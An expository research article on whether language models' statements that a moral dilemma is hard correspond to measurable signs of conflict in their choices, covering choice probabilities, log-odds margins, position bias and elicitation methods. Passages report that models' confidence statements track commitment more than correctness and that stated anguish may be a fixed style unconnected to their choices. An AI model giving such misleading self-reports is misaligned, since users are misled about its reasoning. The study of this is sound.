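# Do language models' statements of moral conflict match the signs of conflict in their behavior?

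## What it means for a model to say a choice is hard and to act as if it is

People now use large language models for help with decisions in which moral duties conflict. The answers often include both a recommendation and a remark about how hard the choice is. Researchers study whether such remarks correspond to anything measurable in how a model chooses, drawing on the psychology of mixed attitudes and the mathematics of choice.

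The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* defines a moral dilemma as a situation in which a person ought to do each of two things and can do either, but cannot do both. In one of the oldest examples, keeping a promise conflicts with preventing harm, because a man has promised to return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has since gone out of his mind. Plato's Socrates thought the man should not return it, and few readers disagree. The choice is harder when the harm is mild and the promise important, and according to the entry, it is doubtful that either duty always takes priority.

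In one of the closer versions, a user has promised a friend to keep a secret, and keeping it will cost a third person some money. The user asks the model what to do in a hundred separate conversations. Each time, the model calls the choice "agonizing" and recommends breaking the promise.

Stated difficulty is whatever a model's text conveys about how hard a choice is, through a rating, hedged wording or a refusal to choose. A behavioral sign of conflict is a measurable feature of the model's choices that should change when two options are closely matched, such as how often the answer flips. The two match if stated difficulty rises and falls with the behavioral signs across many dilemmas. A model whose answers describe every dilemma as agonizing, including the easy ones, does badly on this test even if some of its choices really are close.

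### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) illustrates this with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The model may put 0.95 on "the", put 0.15 on its top candidate and scatter the rest over many others, or put 0.5 on "the" and 0.5 on "a". The last pattern, a near-tie, is the one that matters for a two-option dilemma. Entropy, the usual measure of how widely probability is spread, is low for both the first pattern and the near-tie, so the probabilities of the two answers are more useful for detecting close choices.

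To produce text, the software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. This process, called sampling, is why one prompt can lead to different answers. Researchers can measure a choice probability, the probability that the model gives to one option, in two ways. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, read it directly from the probabilities for the first token of the answer. Others ask the same question many times and count how often the model chooses that option.

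The counts depend on a setting called temperature (T). The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.7 a 70/30 split becomes about 77/23, and as T approaches zero the software picks the most likely token every time, even if its lead is only 51 to 49. A hundred identical recommendations at temperature zero therefore don't show how close the choice was.

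Repeated runs are quite informative at higher temperatures. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) had four models decide whom a robot should help first, with 100 runs at temperature 0.7 in each of 576 conditions. When the choice was between a larger and a smaller group, the answers hardly varied from run to run. An option with a true probability of 0.97 would win all 100 runs only about one time in twenty, so a unanimous result is a sign that the choice was far from even. Some of these trade-offs were not very hard, such as three dementia patients against one, and the models, including GPT-4o, are now old.

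Newer models are, if anything, more decisive. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models ambiguous dilemmas, some about breaking promises, and sampled 60 answers per dilemma at temperature 1. In a core set of 108 dilemmas, the choice probability was between 0.4 and 0.6 on about 6% of dilemmas for the closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with 17% for models with fewer than ten billion parameters. Three years earlier, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, had found high uncertainty in most models on the larger collection from which these dilemmas come.

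Sauter and Schirmer suspect that post-training makes models decisive. Post-training refines a model after it has learned to predict text from very large collections of writing, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* names it as an increasingly important source of improvement. In one common form, people rank alternative answers and developers adjust the model toward the kind they prefer. If raters dislike answers that refuse to commit, the model becomes decisive. This explanation is plausible, but Sauter and Schirmer did not test it. The same raters might also like answers that acknowledge how painful the choice is. Post-training could then make the model's choices firmer and its remarks more anguished without creating any link between the two.

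Many recent systems are reasoning models, which Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes as generating and comparing several outcomes before settling on a final answer. Users can often see some of this process as text. A model may answer differently after reasoning than it does immediately. Wasson and colleagues collected answers given before any reasoning, and they cite earlier work in which elaboration led models to other conclusions. On the ambiguous dilemmas, however, Sauter and Schirmer saw only marginal differences when they switched reasoning on.

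A language model generates the remark that a choice is agonizing one token at a time, as it does all its text. Such remarks are common in human writing about dilemmas, so they are likely continuations of a prompt that describes one. Wasson and colleagues point out that the objective of predicting the next token doesn't require a model to weigh the values at stake. It also doesn't require the remark to depend on whatever produced the choice.

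Some evidence suggests that models' moral language is partly a fixed style. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scored models' explanations of six dilemmas by stage of moral reasoning, from pre-conventional through conventional to post-conventional. The average score ranged only from 5.28 for a dilemma about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem, and each model's responses were almost interchangeable across dilemmas (intraclass correlation above 0.90). A tone that hardly varies between dilemmas can't reveal much about which ones are hard. However, two explanations can be at the same stage and still weigh different facts, so the paper's conclusion that the models are not reasoning about the dilemmas at all goes too far.

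### Four routes to an even choice

Suppose now that the model gives 50 answers for keeping the promise and 50 for breaking it. This split could reflect conflict, indifference, uncertainty or noise. The model may be conflicted because the reasons on both sides are strong, as with a solemn promise and a serious loss. It may be indifferent because both are weak, as with a trivial promise and the loss of a few coins. It may be uncertain because the prompt omits a fact the answer depends on. Or the split may be noise, because the answer doesn't depend on anything in the dilemma.

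Psychologists ran into the confusion of conflict with indifference when they measured attitudes on a single scale from negative to positive. Priester and Petty (1996) use Hamlet as their example: a "neutral" mark for his attitude to suicide would hide everything of interest about it. The remedy is to measure the positive strength P and the negative strength N separately. Martins, Pisaia and colleagues (2026), in *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition*, use a standard index that combines them:

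(P + N)/2 − |P − N|

The first term is the average intensity of the two sides, and the second subtracts the gap between them. *Ambivalence versus Valence* describes most such indices as intensity plus similarity. For the promise, let P be the strength of the reasons for keeping it and N the strength of the reasons against.

| P | N | Net balance (P − N) | Index | Smaller of P and N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
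| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 1 |

The top two rows have the same net balance, zero, but very different index values. The last column shows a simpler measure by the psychologist Kaplan, which gives a lopsided choice (5 against 1) the same score as a weak but even one (1 against 1). The index gives the lopsided choice a lower score.

A choice probability behaves like the net balance. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, show why in a formal account of people who hold several priorities at once, a condition they call internal pluralism. Each priority j has a weight ωⱼ and favors the first option over the second by an amount δⱼ, which is negative if it favors the second. In the simplest case the account keeps two running totals:

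s⁺ = Σ ωⱼ · max(δⱼ, 0)  and  s⁻ = Σ ωⱼ · max(−δⱼ, 0)

Their sum r is the total strength of the reasons, and their difference κ is how far the reasons favor one option over the other. If r falls below a cutoff, the person is indifferent. Flanigan and Si's example is a trolley that will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. If r is large enough but κ is small relative to r, the person is in conflict, as in a choice between one's mother and a thousand strangers. Otherwise the person has a clear preference.

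Setting both cutoffs to zero forces an answer. With the usual logistic curve, the probability of the first option is then 1/(1 + e^(−βκ)), where a larger β means less noise. This probability doesn't depend on the total strength r. For example, if the reasons for keeping the promise total 0.45 and those for breaking it total 0.40, the net lean κ is 0.05. It is also 0.05 in a trivial case with totals of 0.05 and 0. With β = 4, the probability of the first option is 55% in both cases, although only the first involves conflict. The standard models for learning preferences from paired comparisons, including Bradley–Terry, have this form.

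Under the same formula, a model can have strong reasons on both sides and still make nearly the same choice every time, provided there is little noise. If β is raised to 100, the same small lean produces the first option 99.3% of the time. Flanigan and Si wrote about people, and it is an open question whether a language model contains anything like their two totals. Still, the formula gives researchers a reason to compare dilemmas with one another, because if β stays the same, a smaller lean always brings the probability closer to 50%. Above 99%, this change is hard to detect by counting answers, so researchers need the margin, which is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers.

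Some priorities do not show up in single choices. For example, someone who wants a rule to help whoever has fared worst cannot judge what it does in one case without knowing what it does in the others. Flanigan and Si prove that for certain priorities of this kind, the evidence on the two sides cancels exactly, so no number of forced comparisons will reveal them. In their simulations, a learner also needs considerably fewer questions when people can report conflict or indifference instead of having to choose. Likewise, an accurate statement that a choice is hard could provide information that the choice itself does not.

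Uncertainty differs from conflict because the strengths of the reasons are unknown. *U-Space* (2026) includes examples from arithmetic. One prompt asks for each customer's share of a shipping charge made up of freight, duty and handling, but nobody recorded the handling fee. A moral counterpart is Sartre's student, who must either join the fight against the Germans or stay with his mother. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some readers attribute the difficulty to his not knowing whether he would make any difference to the war, while others hold that the two obligations are equally weighty. A researcher can test which explanation is right by supplying the missing fact and checking whether hesitation shrinks, as it should if it came from ignorance rather than conflict.

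Noise is harder to isolate. Sauter and Schirmer surveyed 132 people on 20 dilemmas, 12 of which split the respondents between 30/70 and 70/30. Two small models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, had a similar share of near-even choices, but on different dilemmas. They matched the human verdict (for, against or ambiguous) only 30 to 35% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among three equally common verdicts. Sauter and Schirmer read the models' indecision as random, which is probably right, though a model could also be torn over different dilemmas than people are. The human figure is also ambiguous, since a divided group may consist of individuals who are each quite sure.

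The way choices are measured can also make a model look evenly split when it isn't. Sauter and Schirmer average over both orders of the options, so a model that always picks the option listed first scores exactly 0.5. They also enter 0.5 for any wording of a question to which a model gives no valid answer, so a model that repeatedly refuses to answer can look evenly split too.

Steady choices are no easier to interpret. When a question about preferences has no determinate answer, models often fall back on fixed rules such as alphabetical order, according to *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026). These choices are perfectly stable but have no reasons behind them. Adding an explicit option to answer "uncertain" stopped this behavior in some settings but not in others. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) offered models a coin flip in dilemmas about allocating a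 donor kidney, and they expressed indecision far less often than human respondents did. Every model in *ABHBench* (2026) was more stable on moral choices than on other choices.

Giving models more answer options helps only up to a point. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds "Equal" and "Depends" to the two actions in a moral dilemma, which lets a model distinguish missing context from evenly balanced options. But "Equal" covers both a solemn promise weighed against a serious loss and a trivial promise weighed against a few coins, so it doesn't show whether the choice is hard.

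### Function and feeling

None of this requires a model to feel anything. Research on people also separates having opposing evaluations from feeling torn. Gu, Luo and Guo (2026), in *Multimodal Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition with Bidirectional Audio–Text Cross-Attention*, credit Priester and Petty with showing that the positive and negative sides of an attitude jointly determine how ambivalent a person feels but are not the same construct as that feeling. For a model, the question is only about function, namely whether its text about difficulty varies with the balance and strength of whatever drives the choice. Finding that it does would not settle whether the model suffers. It also would not show that the text is a faithful report, because a faithful report must be caused by the process it describes.

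The word "agonizing" is also ambiguous because it can describe how much harm or loss a choice involves instead of how close the choice is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an army medic who must amputate a soldier's leg with too little anesthetic. The medic has no doubt about what to do and still feels intense regret. A model that recommends breaking the promise a hundred times out of a hundred could be using "agonizing" in the medic's sense, so its consistency would not be evidence against its use of the word. The hundred identical answers would be strong evidence against the model's statement if it had said that the choice could go either way.

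## How a model's stated difficulty is obtained

Spontaneous remarks such as "agonizing" are hard to compare across dilemmas, so researchers usually ask the model for a report in a fixed format. Here are five formats, applied to the dilemma of the user who has promised to keep a friend's secret.

| Format | Question to the model | What the researcher records |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty rating | How hard is this choice, from 0 to 9? | The number in the reply |
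| Probability-weighted rating | The same question | The average of the digits, each weighted by the probability the model gives it |
| Confidence figure | What should I do, and how confident are you, from 0 to 100? | The number in the reply |
| Hedging count | What should I do, and why? | The number of hedging words in the explanation |
| Option not to choose | Keep the secret, tell, or flip a coin? | The share of runs in which the model takes the third option |

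### Ratings and favored numbers

A numerical rating is the easiest report to collect, but models reuse a few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six models answer questions about general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions, and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Each model's three most frequent numbers made up 78% to 92% of its confidence ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of the questions, and only 79% of those answers were right. If models rate difficulty the same way, one might rate nearly every dilemma 8, and its ratings would vary too little to show whether they track signs of conflict in its behavior.

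Choosing a suitable scale helps a little. Dai and Wang measured how well confidence separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones, relative to how well the model did on the questions. On this measure, where 1 is ideal, switching to a scale from 0 to 20 raised GPT-5.2 from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse. Models still gave round numbers on odd ranges such as 0 to 73, and their replies still clustered near the top of a scale from 60 to 100. These results are for confidence on questions with known answers, so the best scale for difficulty could be different.

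The probability-weighted rating recovers some of what rounding hides. Let p(k) be the probability that the model gives to digit k as its next token, and let M be the sum of p(k) over all digits on the scale. The rating is

R = Σ k · p(k) / M

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.05, 0.55 and 0.40 to the replies 6, 7 and 8 for one dilemma, and 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05 for another. The most likely reply is 7 in both cases, but R is 7.35 for the first and 6.65 for the second.

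*Don't Ask* (2026) compared the most likely digit with the weighted rating on 32,000 self-ratings. The most likely digit had an entropy of 0.53 to 1.06 bits, depending on what the model was rating, and the weighted rating had 0.85 to 1.54 bits. The weighted rating also followed the models' internal activity more closely, so its extra spread was not just noise.

M is worth reporting too, because a small M means that the model was about to write something other than a rating, such as a refusal. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) discarded every rating for which M was below 0.20. Some providers return only a short list of likely tokens, which may omit some digits. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), which used a moral questionnaire with ratings from 0 to 5, gave any missing digit the lowest probability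 on the list. This slightly overstates the model's uncertainty. That paper also computed the variance around the average, which distinguishes a firm 3 from an even split between 1 and 5.

Weighted ratings work best on single-digit scales. Some models split numbers into separate digits, so on a scale from 0 to 20, a first token of "1" could mean 1 or be the start of any number from 10 to 19. This makes weighted ratings awkward to use with the scale that did best for Dai and Wang.

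### Confidence in being right and difficulty of choosing

Confidence figures are popular because researchers know how to score them. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, a model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Researchers can't run this test on most moral dilemmas, because they have no answer key.

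Confidence can also be low when a choice involves no conflict, or high when the conflict is strong. A model that has never seen the name of a small town's mayor should have low confidence in its guess, but it has no conflicting reasons to weigh. A model might also be certain that two duties are equally weighty and that either choice is permissible. It could then be very confident that its recommendation is acceptable, even though the two options are evenly balanced.

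Even for factual questions, stated confidence seems to reflect more than correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence in a separate step. The models learned only afterwards that they could either show the answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know." Kumaran then measured how well the confidence ratings separated the answers models showed from those they withheld, and right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across four models and two sets of questions, ratings in words separated shown from withheld answers better than right from wrong ones, by 0.05 to 0.26. Confidence read from the answer's token probabilities showed little or no such gap in most cases.

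A model whose stated confidence was purely an estimate of correctness could also produce this pattern if it withheld every answer below some cutoff. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with the token probabilities. The remainder still predicted the later decision but was close to chance at predicting correctness. The argument assumes that token probabilities capture most of the information the model has about whether its answer is correct, which is plausible but not guaranteed. If the result carries over to dilemmas, a confidence figure mostly indicates whether the model would stand by its recommendation. A model could do that and still find the choice hard, as the army medic would with the amputation.

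A model can state a confidence figure without making a recommendation. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, gave this small model 31 versions of the trolley problem and coded one response to each. Fifteen versions varied the means of diverting the trolley, such as a lever, a bribe or a military order, and the other 16 varied who the people were. All 31 responses gave a numeric confidence out of 10, but 4 of the 15 and 7 of the 16 made no definite choice. On the plain lever version, the response gave a confidence of 8 and left the decision to "one's moral and philosophical perspective." It is unclear what the 8 refers to, and a researcher who saved only that number would have recorded a fairly confident decision that the model never made.

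The ratings are somewhat related to whether a response made a choice. In the published coding, they average 8.5 for the 20 responses with a definite choice and 7.4 for the 11 without one. All four ratings below 8 came from responses that made no choice, and every 9 came with a choice. However, seven of the 11 undecided responses also gave an 8, so an 8 is very weak evidence of whether a response made a choice.

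This is weak evidence in any case, because each prompt received only one response and no human coder has independently repeated the AI-assisted coding. Some cases were borderline, such as a response that called pulling the lever the most rational choice and then denied that any answer was right. Others contained phrases such as "wouldn't rate it a 10," which a simple script would record as a 10.

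### Counting hedges

Hedges can be counted in the explanation that the model already writes, so no special question is needed. The simplest method is a word list. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) applied one to explanations of moral verdicts. It counts words such as "might," "perhaps," "probably" and "unclear" as hedges, and words such as "clearly" and "definitely" as signs of confidence. It ignores a match if a negation appears in the three tokens before it, so "not clearly" counts as neither, and the doubt it expresses goes unrecorded.

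These lists measure uncertainty about statements, which is only part of stated difficulty. "This is an agonizing choice, but you should tell" contains no listed word, and neither does "there is no one right answer," which appears in several of the undecided Llama responses. But "your friend might never find out" counts as a hedge, although the doubt is about a fact and not about what to do. "May" is a particular problem in moral writing because it can also express permission, as in "you may break the promise."

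A second language model can pick out hedges that a short list would miss. The extraction prompt in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) catches "to the best of my recollection," for example. The prompt accepts only phrases that would fit a sentence on any topic. This rule makes sense for factual answers, but it would exclude remarks that matter in a dilemma, such as "it depends on how solemn the promise was." A list for dilemmas would need words for difficulty and balance as well as for doubt. A researcher should also divide the count by the length of the explanation, since longer texts contain more words of every kind.

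### An option not to choose

An explicit third option lets a model decline to choose without breaking the required format. *Who Gets the Kidney?* tested such an option in 14 scenarios, each with two patients and one kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependent children. Nine scenarios varied a single attribute, and five set attributes against each other. The prompt offered "Choose Patient A," "Flip a coin" and "Choose Patient B." Each model answered the series 60 times at temperature 1, with its earlier answers still in the conversation, to match the procedure for the human participants.

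The models rarely took the coin. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used it most, did so far less often than the human participants. The models were also more uniform when the coin was not available. People went against the majority choice in 17% of their responses, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the models.

The low rate might have reflected a reluctance to leave a life to chance, so the study replaced the coin with other options:

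- "Both patients deserve the kidney"
- "Neither patient deserves the kidney"
- "Both patients are too similar"
- "I need more information"

These wordings are more informative than a coin flip because they distinguish some of the reasons a model might choose evenly between the options. For instance, the third fits a close match, and the fourth fits uncertainty. Most models rarely chose any of them. The rate of indecision changed with the wording for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a single wording would have given a misleading figure for those two models.

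The conversation history affected some models' answers. When each scenario came in a fresh conversation, Gemini 1.5 Pro always flipped the coin in two scenarios in which the patients differed only in drinking, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B always did so in one. A run of decisive answers may make another decisive answer more likely. At a temperature of 2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 almost always took the coin, but they also produced a lot of gibberish.

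The human figures are an imperfect standard because people used the coin at similar rates across the scenarios, including those that varied only one attribute. If people used the coin when a choice was close, they should have used it more often in the harder scenarios. Some participants may have chosen it out of a firm moral view that age or drinking should not decide who lives, rather than out of hesitation.

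Training can make models express indecision without teaching them when to do so. The study trained four open models on people's decisions about who should get a kidney, which sometimes were to flip a coin. None of the models expressed indecision before training, and all did afterwards. But more than 60% of their indecisive responses came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. Some of this mismatch was unavoidable, because people disagree and the prompts did not identify the respondent. Even so, expressing indecision more often is not enough to show that a model recognizes hard cases.

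Models take some other third options most of the time. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) let models pass a decision on instead of making it, and included dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. The models escalated between 68% and 100% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B escalated on at least 97% of these dilemmas, although it never flipped the coin in the kidney scenarios at temperature 0 or 2. The dilemmas differ, but the gap is too large for the rate of declining to be a simple measure of difficulty. *Act or Escalate?* interprets the high rates as appropriate uncertainty about ethical questions, but a blanket habit of deferring on ethics would produce the same rates. Rates near 100% are also no more useful for ranking dilemmas by difficulty than rates near zero.

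A refusal is even harder to interpret when refusing isn't one of the listed options. According to *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), many apparent refusals in its moral dilemmas were formatting errors, and small changes to the prompt had a fairly large effect on how often models gave a valid answer. Many models consistently gave valid answers within one or two attempts, but some took many more. Researchers who retry until they get a valid choice should keep the failed attempts, since some may be real refusals.

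### What else is in the prompt

A model's report also depends on what the conversation already contains. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured this effect for factual questions. They held fixed the answers and stated confidence of five open models on four datasets, then read the probability of each answer's tokens after different prompts. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer and also asked for a confidence figure.

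The token score also ranked the answers differently. On the same scale from chance (0.5) to perfect (1), its ability to separate right from wrong answers rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Stated confidence scored 0.702 in both setups, so it did better than the token score in the first and worse in the second. Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt, and moving the word "Answer:" made little difference. Comparing stated difficulty with choice probability in dilemmas could therefore give opposite results under different prompts, so it makes sense to measure the probability under the prompt that elicits the choice.

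A model's stated confidence in an answer can depend on the answer's wording and source. Kim and Kang also supplied answers for the models to rate. On trivia questions, confidence was 0.114 higher for the standard form of a correct answer than for another accepted form, but only 0.056 higher for a correct answer than for a plausible wrong one. When a model had answered wrongly, it was slightly more confident in its own wrong answer than in another model's, even though the prompt didn't identify the source. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite work in which chat models were more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own than when it came from the user.

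Both findings are reasons not to ask for a difficulty rating right after a recommendation. With "you should tell" already in the conversation, the model may give a low rating simply because it fits that text. If the rating comes first, a model that has just rated the dilemma 9 for difficulty may be more likely to hedge or flip the coin. Asking in separate conversations avoids both effects, but the model then rates a dilemma it has not decided in that conversation, so the rating can only be a judgment about the dilemma, not a report on a decision. Studies therefore need to collect ratings both in the same conversation as the decision and in a separate one.

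### A recommended elicitation

For each dilemma, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. In a fresh conversation, ask only for the choice. Repeat this with the options in the opposite order, and read the choice probability under the same prompt.
2. In another fresh conversation, ask only for the difficulty rating, without requesting a recommendation.
3. In a third set of conversations, ask for both. Put the rating first in half of them and the choice first in the other half.

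If the ratings from the second and third steps agree, they probably don't depend on the model seeing its choice. If ratings are lower whenever the choice comes first, they partly reflect commitment to an answer already given. If the choices change when the rating comes first, asking for the rating is affecting the decision whose difficulty it is supposed to measure.

Each rating needs several wordings. "How hard is this choice?" and "How easy is this choice?" should get opposite ratings, and a model that answers 8 to both is repeating a number regardless of the question. Asking "How evenly balanced are the reasons?" and "How much is at stake?" distinguishes a close choice from a painful one, while asking how "agonizing" the choice is does not. The dilemmas should also include one where the reasons clearly favor one option and a trivial tie, such as the choice between hitting a plastic bag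 and hitting an old sandwich. For that tie, useful ratings would be high for balance and low for stakes and difficulty.

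## How close the two answers are in probability

Let p be the choice probability, here the probability that a model recommends keeping the friend's secret. The log-odds L compare it with the probability of the other answer:

L = ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln p − ln(1 − p)

L is positive if the model is more likely to keep the secret, negative if it is more likely to tell, and zero if the two are equally likely. The margin is the absolute value of L, so it measures how close the two answers are regardless of which is more likely. At p = 0.55 the odds are 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and the margin is 0.20. At p = 0.90 the odds are 9 and the margin is 2.20.

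Entropy measures closeness in bits: H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| p | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.08 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.01 |

With two answers, entropy and margin rank choices in the same order, but the margin is better for comparing dilemmas that all look settled. Between p = 0.99 and p = 0.999, entropy hardly changes, while the margin, measured in log-odds, grows by 2.3. The margin is also easy to correct for temperature, because sampling at temperature T divides the log-odds by T. A margin of 1.21 at T = 0.7 corresponds to 0.85 at T = 1. Log-odds also link choices to deliberation time, since in models of accumulating evidence they grow with the speed at which evidence builds toward one option.

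### Tokens and counts

The most direct way to get a margin is to have the model give its whole answer in the first token. Wasson and colleagues asked models which of two situations was morally worse and told them to reply with only the number 1 or 2. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.539 to "1", 0.441 to "2" and 0.02 to everything else. Dividing the first two by their sum, 0.98, gives choice probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. The margin is ln 0.539 − ln 0.441 = 0.20 with or without this step, because the sum cancels. In every model they studied, the two labels together had at least 98% of the probability on average, so ignoring the other tokens left out little of the probability.

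Estimates from repeated answers are much coarser. If the true choice probability is 0.55, the share in a sample of 60 answers will usually fall between 0.42 and 0.68, so a researcher can't be sure which answer the model favors. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, drew 21 answers from each of eleven frontier models on 240 short moral vignettes. They measured closeness as 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is the share of answers choosing one of the two options. This equals 1 at a tie, 0.9 at p = 0.55, and 0 whenever all the answers agree, however strong the model's preference is. They point out that 21 identical answers are still compatible with a probability of up to 13% for the other answer. The margin in log-odds could then be as low as 1.9, or it could be 10.

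Larger samples raise this floor slowly. By the same calculation, 60 identical answers put the margin above about 3.0, and 100 put it above about 3.5. The raw share from a unanimous sample also gives infinite log-odds. The usual fix is to add half an answer to each count, which gives any unanimous sample of 60 a margin of 4.8, whatever the dilemma.

### Correcting for the order of the options

Suppose the log-odds for keeping the secret are +1.2 when that option comes first and −0.8 when it comes second. From the +1.2 alone, a researcher would report a 77% preference for keeping the secret. From the −0.8 alone, the report would be a 69% preference for telling. If v is the model's preference and b is the advantage of coming first, then

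v + b = 1.2  and  v − b = −0.8

Half the sum gives the preference, v = 0.2, and half the difference gives the position effect, b = 1.0, which is five times as large. The corrected choice probability is 0.55, so the model is close to a tie.

The averaging has to come before the absolute value. Taking absolute values first gives margins of 1.2 and 0.8, and their average of 1.0 is just the position effect, which would make a close choice look fairly settled. The position effect, b, is also worth reporting, because a model that always chooses by position also has a corrected preference, v, of zero. If v is large on easy dilemmas, the model's choices at least depend on the content when the content favors one side.

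Position matters most when a choice is close. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on 20 moral dilemmas with ten frontier models, varying the wording of the question, the order of the options and their labels. Rewording the question rarely changed a model's answer when it clearly favored one course, but near a tie, the answers to paired versions split widely. The arithmetic above shows why. With b = 1.0, the two orders give 77% and 31% when the preference is 0.2, but 99.8% and 98.2% when it is 5. Measuring in a single order is therefore least reliable for close dilemmas, which are where a researcher would look for conflict.

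Researchers disagree about the source of the bias. *GYROval* (2026) reviews evidence that models favor particular labels, such as "A", and evidence that they favor particular places in the list, and it treats the bias as specific to each model. The correction works in either case. If "A" always labels the first option, swapping the two actions reverses both effects, so averaging the results from the two orders cancels them.

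Each dilemma needs its own correction for position, because position effects can nearly disappear in an overall average. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) found this with 8,139 ambiguous questions from a test of social bias. Using one fixed order changed the overall rate of declining to answer by only 0.21 percentage points, but 7.8% of individual questions switched between an answer and no answer because of position alone. Averaging also helps with longer lists. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) describes a method for tasks with 20 options that averages log-probabilities over rotated lists and corrects for favored labels. The method cut the flip rate from 33% to 14% and 18%.

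Swapping the order of the options is not enough for yes/no questions. On a scale where the largest possible pull is 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a pull of 0.70 toward the word "no" and 0.21 toward the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no pull toward either word, but when Huang replaced the words with neutral labels, it had a pull of 0.42 toward whichever answer affirmed the question. Asking both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" and averaging the results for each course of action removes the pull toward a particular word or toward affirming the question.

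Another remedy is to leave the answer options out of the prompt. Huang had models state a decision in their own words and used two models to classify it. About 97.5% of the responses made a clear choice according to both classifiers, which agreed 99.3% of the time. The results correlated well (a median of 0.87) with separate ratings of how acceptable each course of action was. But this method only produces counts, so it can't distinguish a margin of 5 from one of 10.

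### Averaging over question forms

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* introduced the approach that later studies followed. Its 2023 survey, MoralChoice, gave 28 models 680 ambiguous scenarios and 687 clear ones. Each scenario came in three forms, which asked the model to name a letter, repeat the chosen action, or answer yes or no to a comparison. Each form presented the two actions in both orders, making six versions. The study estimated probabilities by sampling because the services for GPT-4 and Claude did not provide token probabilities. It sampled ten answers per version for ambiguous scenarios and five for clear ones, then averaged the six estimates with equal weight.

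An average of 0.5 can come from six even splits or from firm answers that contradict one another. The survey's measures separate the two cases, because the entropy of the averaged probability is the sum of two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy within versions + disagreement between versions

For the secret, the two orders gave probabilities of 0.77 and 0.31, which average to 0.54. The entropy of that average is about 1.00 bit, of which 0.84 comes from uncertainty within each order and 0.16 from disagreement between them. A model that always picked the option listed first would also have a total of 1 bit, but all of it would come from disagreement between the orders.

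Even on clear scenarios, OpenAI's text-ada-001 and two of its siblings, among the smallest models in the survey, looked undecided mainly because they gave firm but contradictory answers to different versions of the question. Several small open models were consistent across versions but uncertain within each one. On ambiguous scenarios, GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and a few others had an average entropy of 0.7, equivalent to a split of about 80 to 20 according to the study. A mixture of even splits and unanimous choices could produce the same average, so it doesn't show how many choices were close.

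### How often choices are close

Sauter and Schirmer measure how close the two answers are in probability using boundary mass, the share of scenarios whose choice probability lies within a set distance of 0.5. They collected 60 answers per scenario, ten for each of the six versions in the 2023 design. Llama-2-7B-Chat often gave intermediate probabilities, while GPT-5.1's probabilities peaked sharply near 0 and 1.

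On the 20 scenarios in the human survey, the boundary mass, counting splits of up to 70 to 30, was 0.6 for people and at most 0.2 for the Claude 4.5 and GPT models. The older Claude 3 Haiku reached 0.5. The human figure measures disagreement between people, so the gap doesn't show that the models are more decisive than an individual person. The human figure is also imprecise, because participants were spread over four versions of each scenario and each share is based on about 33 answers.

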